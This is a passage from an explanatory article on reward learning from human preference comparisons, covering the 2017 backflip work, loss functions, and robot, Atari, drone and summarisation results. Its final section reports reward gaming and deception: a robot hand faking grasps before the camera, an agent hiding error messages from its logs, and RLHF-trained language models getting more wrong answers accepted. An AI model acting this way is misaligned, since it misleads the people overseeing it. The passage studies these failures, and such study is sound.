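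Suppose the sums are 3 and 1. The strengths are 20.1 and 2.7, so the chance of choosing the first clip is 20.1 ÷ 22.8 = 0.881.

The formula makes mistakes almost impossible when the difference is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers would favour the first clip, so its chance becomes

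0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.843

The third step needs a measure of how badly the prediction fits the person's answer, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a single answer, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to that answer. The loss is −ln(0.843) = 0.17 if the person chooses the first clip and −ln(0.157) = 1.85 if they choose the second. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69.

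| | Without random answers | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the first clip, sums 3 and 1 | 0.881 | 0.843 |
| Loss if the person agrees | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Loss if the person disagrees | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Loss if the person disagrees, sums 11 and 1 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

As the last row shows, the allowance limits the loss from any single answer to about 3. Without it, one accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair can add as much to the loss as dozens of sensible answers.

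To reduce the loss, the program changes the network's weights a little at a time. When the person prefers the second clip, the program lowers the predicted rewards throughout the first clip and raises them throughout the second. Every step in a clip gets the same push, because the person's answer doesn't show which moment led to the choice. Over hundreds of comparisons, moments that appear mostly in preferred clips end up with high rewards, while moments that appear equally often in preferred and rejected clips get pushed both ways and stay near the middle.

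### Ties and pairs that people can't judge

People could also answer that the two clips were equally good, which counts as half a vote for each. With sums of 3 and 1, the loss for a tie is the average of 0.17 and 1.85, or 1.01, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the sums are equal. A tie therefore pulls the two sums together. Points are rare in some Atari games, so the program that stood in for a person often saw two clips with no points and declared a tie. These ties were still useful as long as they weren't too common.

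Christiano and colleagues left out pairs of clips that people said they could not compare. This is reasonable for a confusing clip, but if people regularly fail to judge one kind of movement, the program gets little information about it, and the network will still give it some reward.

### Several predictors, and which pairs to show

A neural network could memorise a few hundred answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore held back about 37% of the answers from each network as a check. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

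They also trained several networks, usually three, each on a different random sample of the answers. They put the predicted rewards on a common scale and averaged them. The networks' predictions should differ mainly where the answers are not enough to determine the reward.

The disagreement can help to choose which clips to show next. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict the answer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Consider two pairs:

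| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pair B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average prediction is the same for both pairs, but either answer on pair A would contradict at least one network's prediction. All three networks predict even odds for pair B, which is consistent with either answer. The program therefore shows pair A.

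Christiano and colleagues called this method crude, and in their tests with 700 simulated answers it did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks. They didn't explain why. Perhaps the networks disagree most about strange movements that the agent will soon stop making, so the answers are about behaviour that no longer matters. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose pairs by how much the answer was expected to improve the result, as Akrour's group had done in 2012 with a much simpler reward, but that is much harder to calculate with neural networks.

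### What comparisons leave open

Since only the difference between two sums matters, some rewards that lead to different behaviour predict the same answers. If two 60-step clips have sums of 3 and 1, adding 1 to the reward for every step makes the sums 63 and 61. The difference is still 2 and the prediction is still 0.881, so no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can determine this constant.

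Adding a constant to the reward at every step makes no difference when all runs have the same length, but it can reverse what the agent learns to do when runs can end early, as with the Hopper's ending rule. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Walking straight there in 5 steps earns −5, and wandering for 100 steps earns −100. If the learned reward is 2 points higher on every step, the runs earn +5 and +100, and the agent learns to avoid the goal.

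The problem didn't arise for Christiano and colleagues because their runs all had the same length. Knox and colleagues suspect that the unknown constant is part of the reason equal-length runs are so common. In their own experiments with runs that could end early, learning from summed rewards failed badly until they added a workaround. Comparing clips of different lengths would give some information about the constant, because it would no longer cancel out.

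Comparisons can also fail to show how much better one outcome is than another. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe and earn 0, or gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. On average, gambling earns 0.5 if the prize is worth 11 and loses 0.5 if it is worth 9. But a person who always chooses the clip with the higher reward ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last in both cases, so their answers don't show whether the agent should gamble.

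A less reliable person's answers would make it easier to learn how much better one clip is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two clips are closer in value, so the rate of mistakes shows the size of the difference. When comparing the win with the safe choice, they would choose wrongly about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is worth 11 and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. In practice, nobody would collect enough answers to tell those rates apart. If we model a less reliable person by dividing all the rewards by ten, the error rates become 25% and 29%, and several hundred answers would be enough. This only works if people's mistakes follow the model.

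Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result for language models. Suppose one model corrects a factual error in its answer to one question, and another improves the style of its answer to a different question. Comparing the two models' answers to each question shows that each model wins once, but not which improvement matters more. They conclude that no method that relies only on such choices can reliably find the model people would like best. They also collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better answers, and adding these to the training data gave better results than training on choices alone. The problem may be milder for robots, because people can directly compare clips from two different situations.

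### Whether people judge a clip by its sum

The fit assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox and colleagues give an example where this seems wrong. One clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car about to crash steers away and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total because it ends before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

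The same could happen with the Hopper. A clip of it diving to the right has a high forward speed throughout. If the clip ends just before the robot hits the ground, the sum doesn't include the fall, even though a person can see that the robot is about to fall.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much the agent lost by not acting as well as possible. When actions have predictable results,

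regret = best total from the start − (sum of rewards in the clip + best total from the end)

"Best total" means the most that an agent could still earn from that position. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and is 5 steps from its goal:

| Clip | Best total from the start | Sum of rewards | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
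| Two steps away from it | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The sums are equal, so the usual model predicts that half of people will choose each clip. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the same formula and predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

To test this on real people, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers to steer a delivery van around a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a dollar or two for most moves. The volunteers then compared pairs of short clips. After excluding volunteers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

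Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. The regret model also predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Both models' losses are still high. A model that gave every actual answer a probability of about 57% would have a loss of 0.57, and 0.62 corresponds to 54%. Some answers were ties, which keep the loss high even for a perfect model.

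With about 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted with the regret model also led to nearly perfect driving more often than those fitted with the summed-reward model. With a few hundred answers or more, both models always produced nearly perfect policies, although the regret model's were usually slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, which produced policies worse than random driving without them.

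This is good evidence that people consider more than the sum of rewards, at least in a small task whose payoffs they have learned in dollars. Using regret for a backflip would be harder because the program would need to know the best total achievable from every position, which changes whenever the learned reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated this total with a collection of policies prepared in advance. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best possible behaviour, which is doubtful for a body that nobody has ever controlled.

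Using the wrong model may also do less harm than one would expect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret and the program assumes that they judge by the sum. The program then learns, for each step, how much worse the action was than the best one available. In the example above, it learns 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. For predictable actions without discounting, this equals

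reward + best total from the next position − best total from the present one

which is the true reward plus a safe hint of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell described, with the ideal potential. An agent that maximises it should therefore learn the right behaviour, and probably faster. But the unknown constant can still spoil this. If the fit happens to add 2 to every step, a step towards the goal earns 2 and a step away earns 0, so the agent can collect points forever by going back and forth.

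*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies another approach, which is to get people to judge clips the way the program assumes they do. It notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to fit and so much other research uses it. Written instructions probably already have some of this effect. For example, when Christiano and colleagues told people to prioritize movement to the right, they were asking for something close to a sum.

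### Limiting the effect of wrong answers

Muslimani and colleagues kept the sums and changed the loss. Their 2026 method, Soft-TAC, trains the reward to maximise a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the score that had helped people tune the lunar lander by hand. For each pair,

loss = 1 − y × tanh(A − B)

Here y is 1 if the person chose the first clip and −1 if they chose the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the loss for one answer lies between 0 and 2. With sums of 3 and 1, the loss is 0.04 if the person chose the clip with the higher sum and 1.96 if they chose the other.

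More important than the size of the loss is how strongly a contradicting answer pushes the program to change its prediction, which depends on the slope of the loss:

| Predicted difference | Plain cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0008 | almost 0 |

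With plain cross-entropy, a person's answer has the most influence when it contradicts a confident prediction by the program. This helps if the prediction is wrong, but a mistaken answer will keep counteracting the correct ones. Soft-TAC gives almost no influence to answers that contradict confident predictions, so it may also discount a correct answer when the program's prediction is wrong.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, wrong answers don't change which reward is best as long as fewer than half of the answers on each pair are wrong. Random slips meet this condition, but wrong answers about a clip that misleads nearly everyone do not. The paper compares Soft-TAC with plain cross-entropy. A comparison with the 2017 version would have been more informative, because its allowance for random answers already removes much of the push from hopeless cases,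 as the table shows.

For the Hopper, they used the ratings that Kharyal and colleagues had collected from six people and turned them into pairs. One person's 114 ratings produced 4,703 pairs, which would have taken about five hours to answer directly at four seconds each. The pairs contain no more information than the ratings did, but they let the researchers test a method designed for comparisons. They also tested it on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, and on the lunar lander:

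| Task | Plain cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, average score | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Reacher, average score (0 is best) | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |

On the Hopper the two losses did equally well (p = 0.401), and each was ahead for three of the six people. The differences on the other two tasks favour Soft-TAC but aren't statistically significant.

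Both Hopper scores are also low, close to the 1,000 points that a Hopper earns by standing still, though the averages don't show what the robots did. The raters may have wanted something other than the standard reward, since Kharyal and colleagues had found that people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. The scores may also be low because the researchers fitted each reward once, to a fixed set of clips, and never asked people about what the new agents did.

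Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. To teach fast driving, Muslimani and colleagues learned a single weight, for progress along the track, and left the rest of the reward fixed. Cross-entropy settled on a weight of about 0.5, which led to an average lap time of 277.7 seconds. Soft-TAC settled on about 7, and the average fell to 270.7 seconds. The weight mattered because it determined how much speed counted against everything else in the reward, whereas scaling the whole reward up or down wouldn't have changed the best way to drive. The two rewards agreed with the preferences almost equally well, with alignment scores of 0.965 for cross-entropy and 0.97 for Soft-TAC, so the difference became clear only when the researchers trained drivers on both.

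## Training the robot on the learned reward, and what came of it

Once a program has fitted a reward to people's answers, an agent still has to learn from it, and as it learns it starts to do things that nobody has compared yet. For this reason Christiano and colleagues did the fitting and the training together, in three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total predicted reward.
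2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Another program refits the reward to the answers collected so far and passes the new version to the policy.

The agent keeps practising while the person decides, so it never has to wait for an answer.

At the start, the policy moves the robot at random. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from this stage, so with a budget of 700, the first 175 showed an untrained robot. The rate of new comparisons then fell to half its initial value by 2 million steps and a quarter by 6 million. Early comparisons point the agent in roughly the right direction, and later ones cover behaviour that the untrained robot never produced.

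The reward keeps changing during training, so Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that cope well with this. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Small updates can leave an agent exploring too little when its reward changes, so they added a small bonus for acting unpredictably. They also shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, since comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward.

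### Eight robots with a hidden score

The first tests used eight standard simulated robot tasks, including the Hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "Ant", a reaching arm and two pole-balancing tasks. The researchers hid each task's written reward from the agent. With 700 comparisons, the agents came close to agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. People's answers were usually a little less useful than the simulated evaluator's, and at worst about half as efficient.

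Each result for human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five. Christiano and colleagues found that training on a learned reward was less stable and varied more between runs, so a single run could easily be lucky or unlucky. Progress on the Hopper was irregular because one contractor did not give answers on schedule. One of the researchers judged two of the eight tasks. The general finding, that a few hundred comparisons can replace the reward on these tasks, is fairly safe because it held for eight different robots, but the exact ratio between human and simulated answers is much less certain.

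With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the simulated answers came only from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. This is plausible, since fitting raises the reward for every step of a preferred clip, including the crouch before a jump, whereas a written reward for forward speed gives no reward for the crouch.

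In effect, the learned reward includes its own hints. These hints aren't guaranteed to have the safe form that Ng, Harada and Russell described, so they could also teach an agent the wrong behavior. On these eight tasks, they seem to have helped more than they hurt.

People can also supply hints deliberately. For the Ant, contractors were instructed to judge first by whether the robot stood upright, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. Their answers worked significantly better than the simulated evaluator's, even though the final score came from the Ant's ordinary reward. That reward already included a simple bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than people's judgement of posture. Some of the credit belongs to the instructions, because somebody had to realise that posture should come first.

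### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder. The agent had to learn from the screen, and people answered about 5,500 questions per game. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*. They approached that level more slowly on *Seaquest* and *Qbert*. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* they improved a lot but never reached it. People's answers worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues list several possible reasons, including mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and answers that arrived in bursts and so covered only a narrow part of the game.

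With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of *Qbert*, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. Simulated answers eventually worked on the game, so the learning algorithm was probably not the main problem. Christiano and colleagues think the short clips were confusing and hard to judge. Leike and colleagues reported that the system "failed to work at all" on both *Qbert* and *Breakout*. That is harsher than the results in Christiano and colleagues' paper, where agents trained on simulated answers scored 20 on *Breakout*, or 50 with enough answers.

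In the driving game *Enduro*, an agent trained on people's comparisons beat one that the same algorithm trained on the game's true score, though DQN, another algorithm of the time, achieved similar results from the true score. The player earns points by overtaking cars, which an agent moving at random hardly ever does. The simulated evaluator therefore had nothing to reward in most clips, but people tended to prefer clips in which the car made progress towards passing another.

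Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari agent cost about $25 for roughly a day of computing on a rented machine, and $36 for the five hours of labour, at the US minimum wage, needed to make 5,000 comparisons. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little, because computing already cost nearly as much as labour. This holds for tasks that anyone can judge at minimum wage, but if the evaluator had to be an engineer or a surgeon, labour would again be most of the cost.

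### The backflip in full

The hidden-score tests show that comparisons can recover a reward that somebody has already written. The backflip tested the intended use, where the evaluator has only a mental picture of the goal. One of the researchers served as the evaluator.

After about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of judging, the Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. OpenAI reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience in that time, because the simulation ran much faster than real time. Each comparison showed two clips of about a second and a half, so the evaluator saw at most 45 minutes of behaviour, or about 1% of the total, and the learned reward scored the rest.

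The researchers taught two more behaviours in the same way. The Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot with a front and a back leg, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In *Enduro*, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep its car level with others instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly level much of the time but made mistakes when the background changed. This goal conflicts with the game's score, so the agent can't have learned it from the usual reward.

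In all three cases, the evaluator only had to recognise progress. But the evidence is weaker than for the benchmarks, because no score existed for these behaviours and the researchers gave all the feedback themselves. Because they had designed the system, they probably knew better than a contractor which early, clumsy movements to encourage.

### When all the comparisons come first

To test whether people need to keep making comparisons throughout training, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning and then trained the agent on the resulting reward. The results were poor. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements.

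The learned reward captured only part of the true reward. All the clips came from an untrained player, who misses the ball often and rarely scores, so the answers would contain a lot of evidence that missing is bad and little that scoring is good. If the learned reward is −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else, a player who wins a game 21–1 earns −1. A player who keeps the rally going forever earns 0, which makes endless rallying the best possible strategy.

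Leike and colleagues explain the failure slightly differently. When feedback stops early, the agent goes on exploring and reaches situations that no comparison covers. The network has to extrapolate the reward there, and if its estimate is too high, the agent will seek those situations out. Both problems could occur together, since the network had probably been trained on few long rallies before the agent learned to return the ball.

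In the full system, the rallies would soon appear in the clips, and a person could prefer a clip in which the agent scores. The next version of the reward would make rallying less attractive. Editing a written reward usually means starting a new training run, but here the correction takes a few seconds and happens while the agent is still learning. It works only if the evaluator notices the problem, and they may not, because a two-second clip of a competent rally doesn't look wrong.

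### One flip, two flips and a video

Two years later, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, compared three ways of teaching the Hopper to backflip. One agent trained on OpenAI's written formula and another on 350 comparisons. The third used their own method, which starts from one video of the finished movement. A person sees a clip of about 0.3 seconds from the video next to the robot's attempt at the same moment and rates the similarity from 1 to 5. A network learns to predict the rating, and the agent maximises the prediction. After training, the researchers counted the flips in eight seconds and added up the reward under the written formula:

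| Method | Human answers | Flips in 8 seconds | Total under the written formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written formula | None | 2 | 19,860 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 1 | 2,064 |
| One video with similarity ratings | 350 | 2 | 3,365 |

On this evidence, comparisons came last, but a difference of one flip is very little to go on. The test also used only 350 comparisons, well under half of the 900 that the 2017 backflip took. And the video method had an advantage that a new task might not offer. Its video showed the best run of the agent trained on the written formula, so it could be made only after someone had defined a backflip.

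The scores in the last column are better evidence about the formula than about the methods. A full turn at a height of 1.2 metres earns about 1,070 points from the spin and height terms, so two flips should earn a little over 2,100. The agent trained on the formula earned more than nine times as much. Most of the extra presumably came from the motor term, which rewards forceful joint movements. If so, much of the agent's effort had little to do with flipping. The agent with the video did the same number of flips but earned a sixth as many points.

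Gandhi and colleagues then replaced the robot's video with a six-second YouTube clip of a person doing a backflip. With 365 ratings, the Hopper learned to flip from that too. The human rater could match the stages of the Hopper's movement to those of the person's, despite their different bodies. A video of a person can therefore be useful for training a robot, as long as someone is willing to judge how similar their movements are.

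In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. Their robot first explores on its own to produce a variety of movements, which makes the early questions more informative. The program also stores past experience and rescores it each time the reward changes, whereas the 2017 algorithm discarded each batch after using it. Nobody scored the 2017 and 2021 flips on a common scale, so they may not be equally good.

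The same researchers give an example of comparisons correcting a written reward. A simulated two-legged walker trained on its standard reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. Another walker, trained with 200 human comparisons, used both legs and moved more naturally. The written reward had no term for using both legs, but a person watching would immediately notice that one was unused.

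Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave the Hopper the harder task of turning over twice in a single jump. It learned this from 300 comparisons, which the researchers answered in three rounds of 100. When they replaced their reward with one that depends only on the present moment, the Hopper failed to learn the double flip. Such a reward can favor spinning but can't depend on how many times the Hopper has already turned over.

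Their reward uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and depends on the earlier steps of the clip as well as the current one. It also gives each step a weight, so that one decisive moment, such as a fall, can count for more than the rest of the clip. The usual method is the special case in which all the weights are equal and the reward depends only on the current step.

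Kim and colleagues also tested this on standard tasks. They answered the comparisons themselves and trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behaviour:

| Tasks | Learned reward, present moment only | Learned reward with memory | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant finding its way through a maze | 20 | 49 | 59 |
| Hopper and two-legged walker | 62 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm lifting and moving objects | 73 | 75 | 79 |

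The scores for the arm are success rates. The scores for the other tasks are scaled so that 0 matches random movement and 100 matches an expert. Memory made a big difference in the maze but hardly any for the arm.

In the maze, memory raised the score from 26 to 50 even when the answers came from a program that simply added up the task's own reward. So the fact that people take the past into account when they judge can't be the whole reason memory helps. Kim and colleagues think a reward with access to the past is easier to learn from, much like the reward in 2017 that beat the true one.

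### A drone that loops

The most direct successor to the backflip on a real machine is a drone that flies one vertical loop after another, described by Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. They trained the policy in a simulator and then ran it on the real drone, which weighs 220 grams and has four propellers, without further training. One person looked at 1,064 pairs of clips and could judge 1,000 of them. The whole process, including the training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

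The same person had earlier written a reward for this manoeuvre:

reward = 0.5 × speed along a circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalties for jerky commands

This gave Merk and colleagues an unusual opportunity to check a designer's formula against the designer's own eye:

| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula favours clip 1 | 323 | 167 |
| Formula favours clip 2 | 196 | 238 |

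Leaving out 76 ties, they agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers think people judge a loop as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, which are hard to express as a reward for single moments. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because many pairs were probably close. A person also can't see everything that matters in flight. The clips don't show how much energy the drone uses, for instance, and the angle of view affects the judgement.

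This formula would score about 0.21 on the alignment measure that Muslimani and colleagues use. In their lunar lander study, every reward that scored below 0.6 failed completely. Yet the drone trained on this formula also flew the loop, both in the simulator and in reality. A low score apparently matters less when the clips are hard to tell apart than when they include obvious crashes.

So the drone didn't need comparisons to fly a loop. Comparisons were more useful for the next trick, a vertical figure of eight, for which the researchers wrote no reward. The researchers kept every setting the same and changed only what the person making the comparisons looked for, and the real drone flew the new figure.

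Merk and colleagues also changed how the program handles uncertainty. It trains five networks and uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. If the average totals for two clips are 3 and 1, the predicted chance of choosing the first is 99.8% when the standard deviation of each total is 0.5, but only 76% when it is 2. The agent also gets a bonus for trying movements on which the networks disagree. With 1,000 simulated answers, this version scored 382 under the written formula, compared with 239 for a standard method and 432 for training on the formula directly. These scores are averages of only three runs that varied widely, so the ranking of the methods could change with more runs. Adding the bonus without the final refinement, which restarts the worst network at each update, lowered the score to 154.

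### Robots that can't practise for 70 hours

The drone and the Hopper could learn by trial and error in a simulator. A robot that folds clothes or handles plates is harder to simulate, and 70 hours of trial and error on a real arm would be slow and expensive. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore train a policy to reproduce recorded attempts, each labelled with its scores from the learned reward, instead of using the usual kind of reinforcement learning. When the robot is in use, its operator asks for behaviour with high scores.

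They also changed the question that evaluators answer. One attempt at a long task may be faster and the other more careful, so "which is better?" has no clear answer. Evaluators instead compare two whole attempts on qualities that they name themselves, such as speed, safety or neatness, and a single network learns a reward for each description. In four tasks with a real arm (putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, serving toast and setting a table) and two simulated tasks, this approach beat methods that use a single overall preference or a simple success signal by 38 percentage points.

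Keeping the qualities separate also lets users ask for combinations that no recording shows. In one simulated test, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right one. The researchers wanted it placed quickly on the right, and they report that the policy could combine the two qualities. Users can also change the balance between qualities afterwards without retraining, whereas a single total fixes it in advance.

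In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used human comparisons to train a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with two arms and dexterous hands. They used Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device, a large pre-trained model that outsiders can adapt only by submitting examples. For each task, the robot first learned from two hours of demonstrations by an operator in a virtual reality headset. People then made 100 comparisons between attempts. An AI model proposed several sets of moment-by-moment rewards, and the researchers kept the sets whose totals best matched people's choices and trained a reward model on those sets.

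The robot then made 100 attempts at each task. A program labelled each stretch of movement as good if it earned more reward than 70% of the stretches that began in similar-looking situations, and as bad otherwise. The researchers trained a new policy on the labelled stretches and told it to produce good ones. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in close to 100% of attempts at packing a box, inserting a bottle into a carrier and passing a plate from one hand to the other.

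Comparisons were only a small part of this success. Another pre-trained model, trained by the same procedure with the same demonstrations and reward, was much less successful. A person could also demonstrate the tasks, because the robot has a roughly human shape.

Chen and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start and never updated the reward. The same approach failed in *Pong*, but it worked here, probably because the first clips already came from a fairly competent robot, the training kept later behaviour close to what the robot had done before, and there were only two rounds. An agent with more freedom or more time might still have found a mistake in the reward.

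Comparisons can also speed up learning when a person stands by to take over from the robot. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds a preference-based correction to an earlier method that works this way. On an assembly job, the hardest of five tasks with a real arm, the corrected method reached 62.5% success in 122 minutes, while the earlier method reached 10% in 140 minutes.

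Results for walking and running are more modest. *MAPL* (2026), a paper on legged robots, describes preference learning as relatively unexplored in this area because a legged robot has to meet several goals at once. It notes that one earlier system still added carefully written rewards to the learned one to get training started and keep it stable.

*LEMUR* (2026) describes an experiment in which two of the researchers taught the same simulated running robot, Cheetah, with conflicting goals. One preferred fast running, and the other preferred calm movement with little effort. Each answered 200 comparison questions in under half an hour. Training on the first person's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the second's produced a low crouch that covered less ground. Training on both produced a set of policies, including one that balanced the two preferences. Both teachers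 knew the method well, so we can't tell how an ordinary user would have done.

### Summaries of text

Summarizing is another task that is easier to judge than to define. The usual hand-written measure, ROUGE, counts how many words or short phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When it counts single words, "my homework ate the dog" gets a perfect score against "the dog ate my homework". A good summary that uses different words may score badly.

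In 2020, researchers at OpenAI tried both approaches on Reddit posts. They collected a large set of human comparisons between summaries, trained a network to predict which summary people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for a language model. People judged the summaries produced by optimising the learned reward to be better than those produced by optimising ROUGE. They also preferred the model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written, and to those of much larger models that had only learned to imitate examples. Without further training on news, the model summarised news articles nearly as well as people had.

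This comparison is cleaner than any of the backflip studies because the final judges were people, not a formula that one of the methods had trained on. The language model could also already write fluent text before anyone compared its summaries, so the comparisons only had to steer it towards better ones, whereas the Hopper had to learn how to move at the same time.

The method has since spread much further in text than in robotics. Kim and colleagues cite later systems that used human feedback to summarise books, answer questions using a web browser, and follow written instructions. Training on human comparisons then became a standard step in turning language models into chat assistants.

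## Checking the learned reward and finding where it fails

A designer can look for mistakes in a written reward by reading it, but can learn very little from reading the weights of a learned one. The usual check is to hold back some of the comparisons from training and see how often the network predicts the person's choice. A network can pass this test and still lead to terrible behaviour, for several reasons that need different remedies.

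### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

The network had predicted the evaluators' preferences correctly, because they did prefer clips in which the hand seemed to hold something. Testing the reward on held-back comparisons from the same people and the same camera would have confirmed that it was accurate. Finding the error takes information the evaluators lacked, such as the view from a second camera or the simulator's record of what the fingers touched.

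Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when evaluators see only part of the behaviour. They assume that a person who watches a clip forms a belief about what really happened and judges the clip by the return they would expect under that belief. A program that ignores this learns the apparent return instead of the true one. For any policy,

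average apparent return = average true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose the policy with the highest apparent return looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of two problems must then occur, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. In "deceptive inflation", the policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. In "overjustification", the policy gives up true return so that the evaluator underestimates it less.

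The paper's main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the evaluator sees. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 points, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −5. The installation works half the time. If the log shows nothing, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure.

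| What the agent does | True average | Apparent average if the evaluator puts the chance of hiding at 10% | Apparent average at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs, errors visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs, errors hidden | −0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

A trusting evaluator teaches the agent to hide errors, and a suspicious one does not. With these numbers, the change comes at 40%.

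An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally prints nothing, but the agent can print a long log that the person would rather not read. If the evaluator tends to assume that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print the log.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the program an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs. In four toy cases, the standard method never found the best policy. With the description, the program found it three times, once by luck. Some outcomes still look identical to the evaluator. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had chosen to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the evaluator would mind that choice.

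*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea. If people approve of a clip because they believe the robot grasped a ball, the program should treat their approval as approval of grasping, whatever the robot really did. The work is theoretical, and using it would require a good model of what people believe, so a few white lines take much less work where they are enough.

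### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval has a similar effect on language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

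For the stories, the researchers used two different learned rewards. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
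| Stories, reward learned from general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

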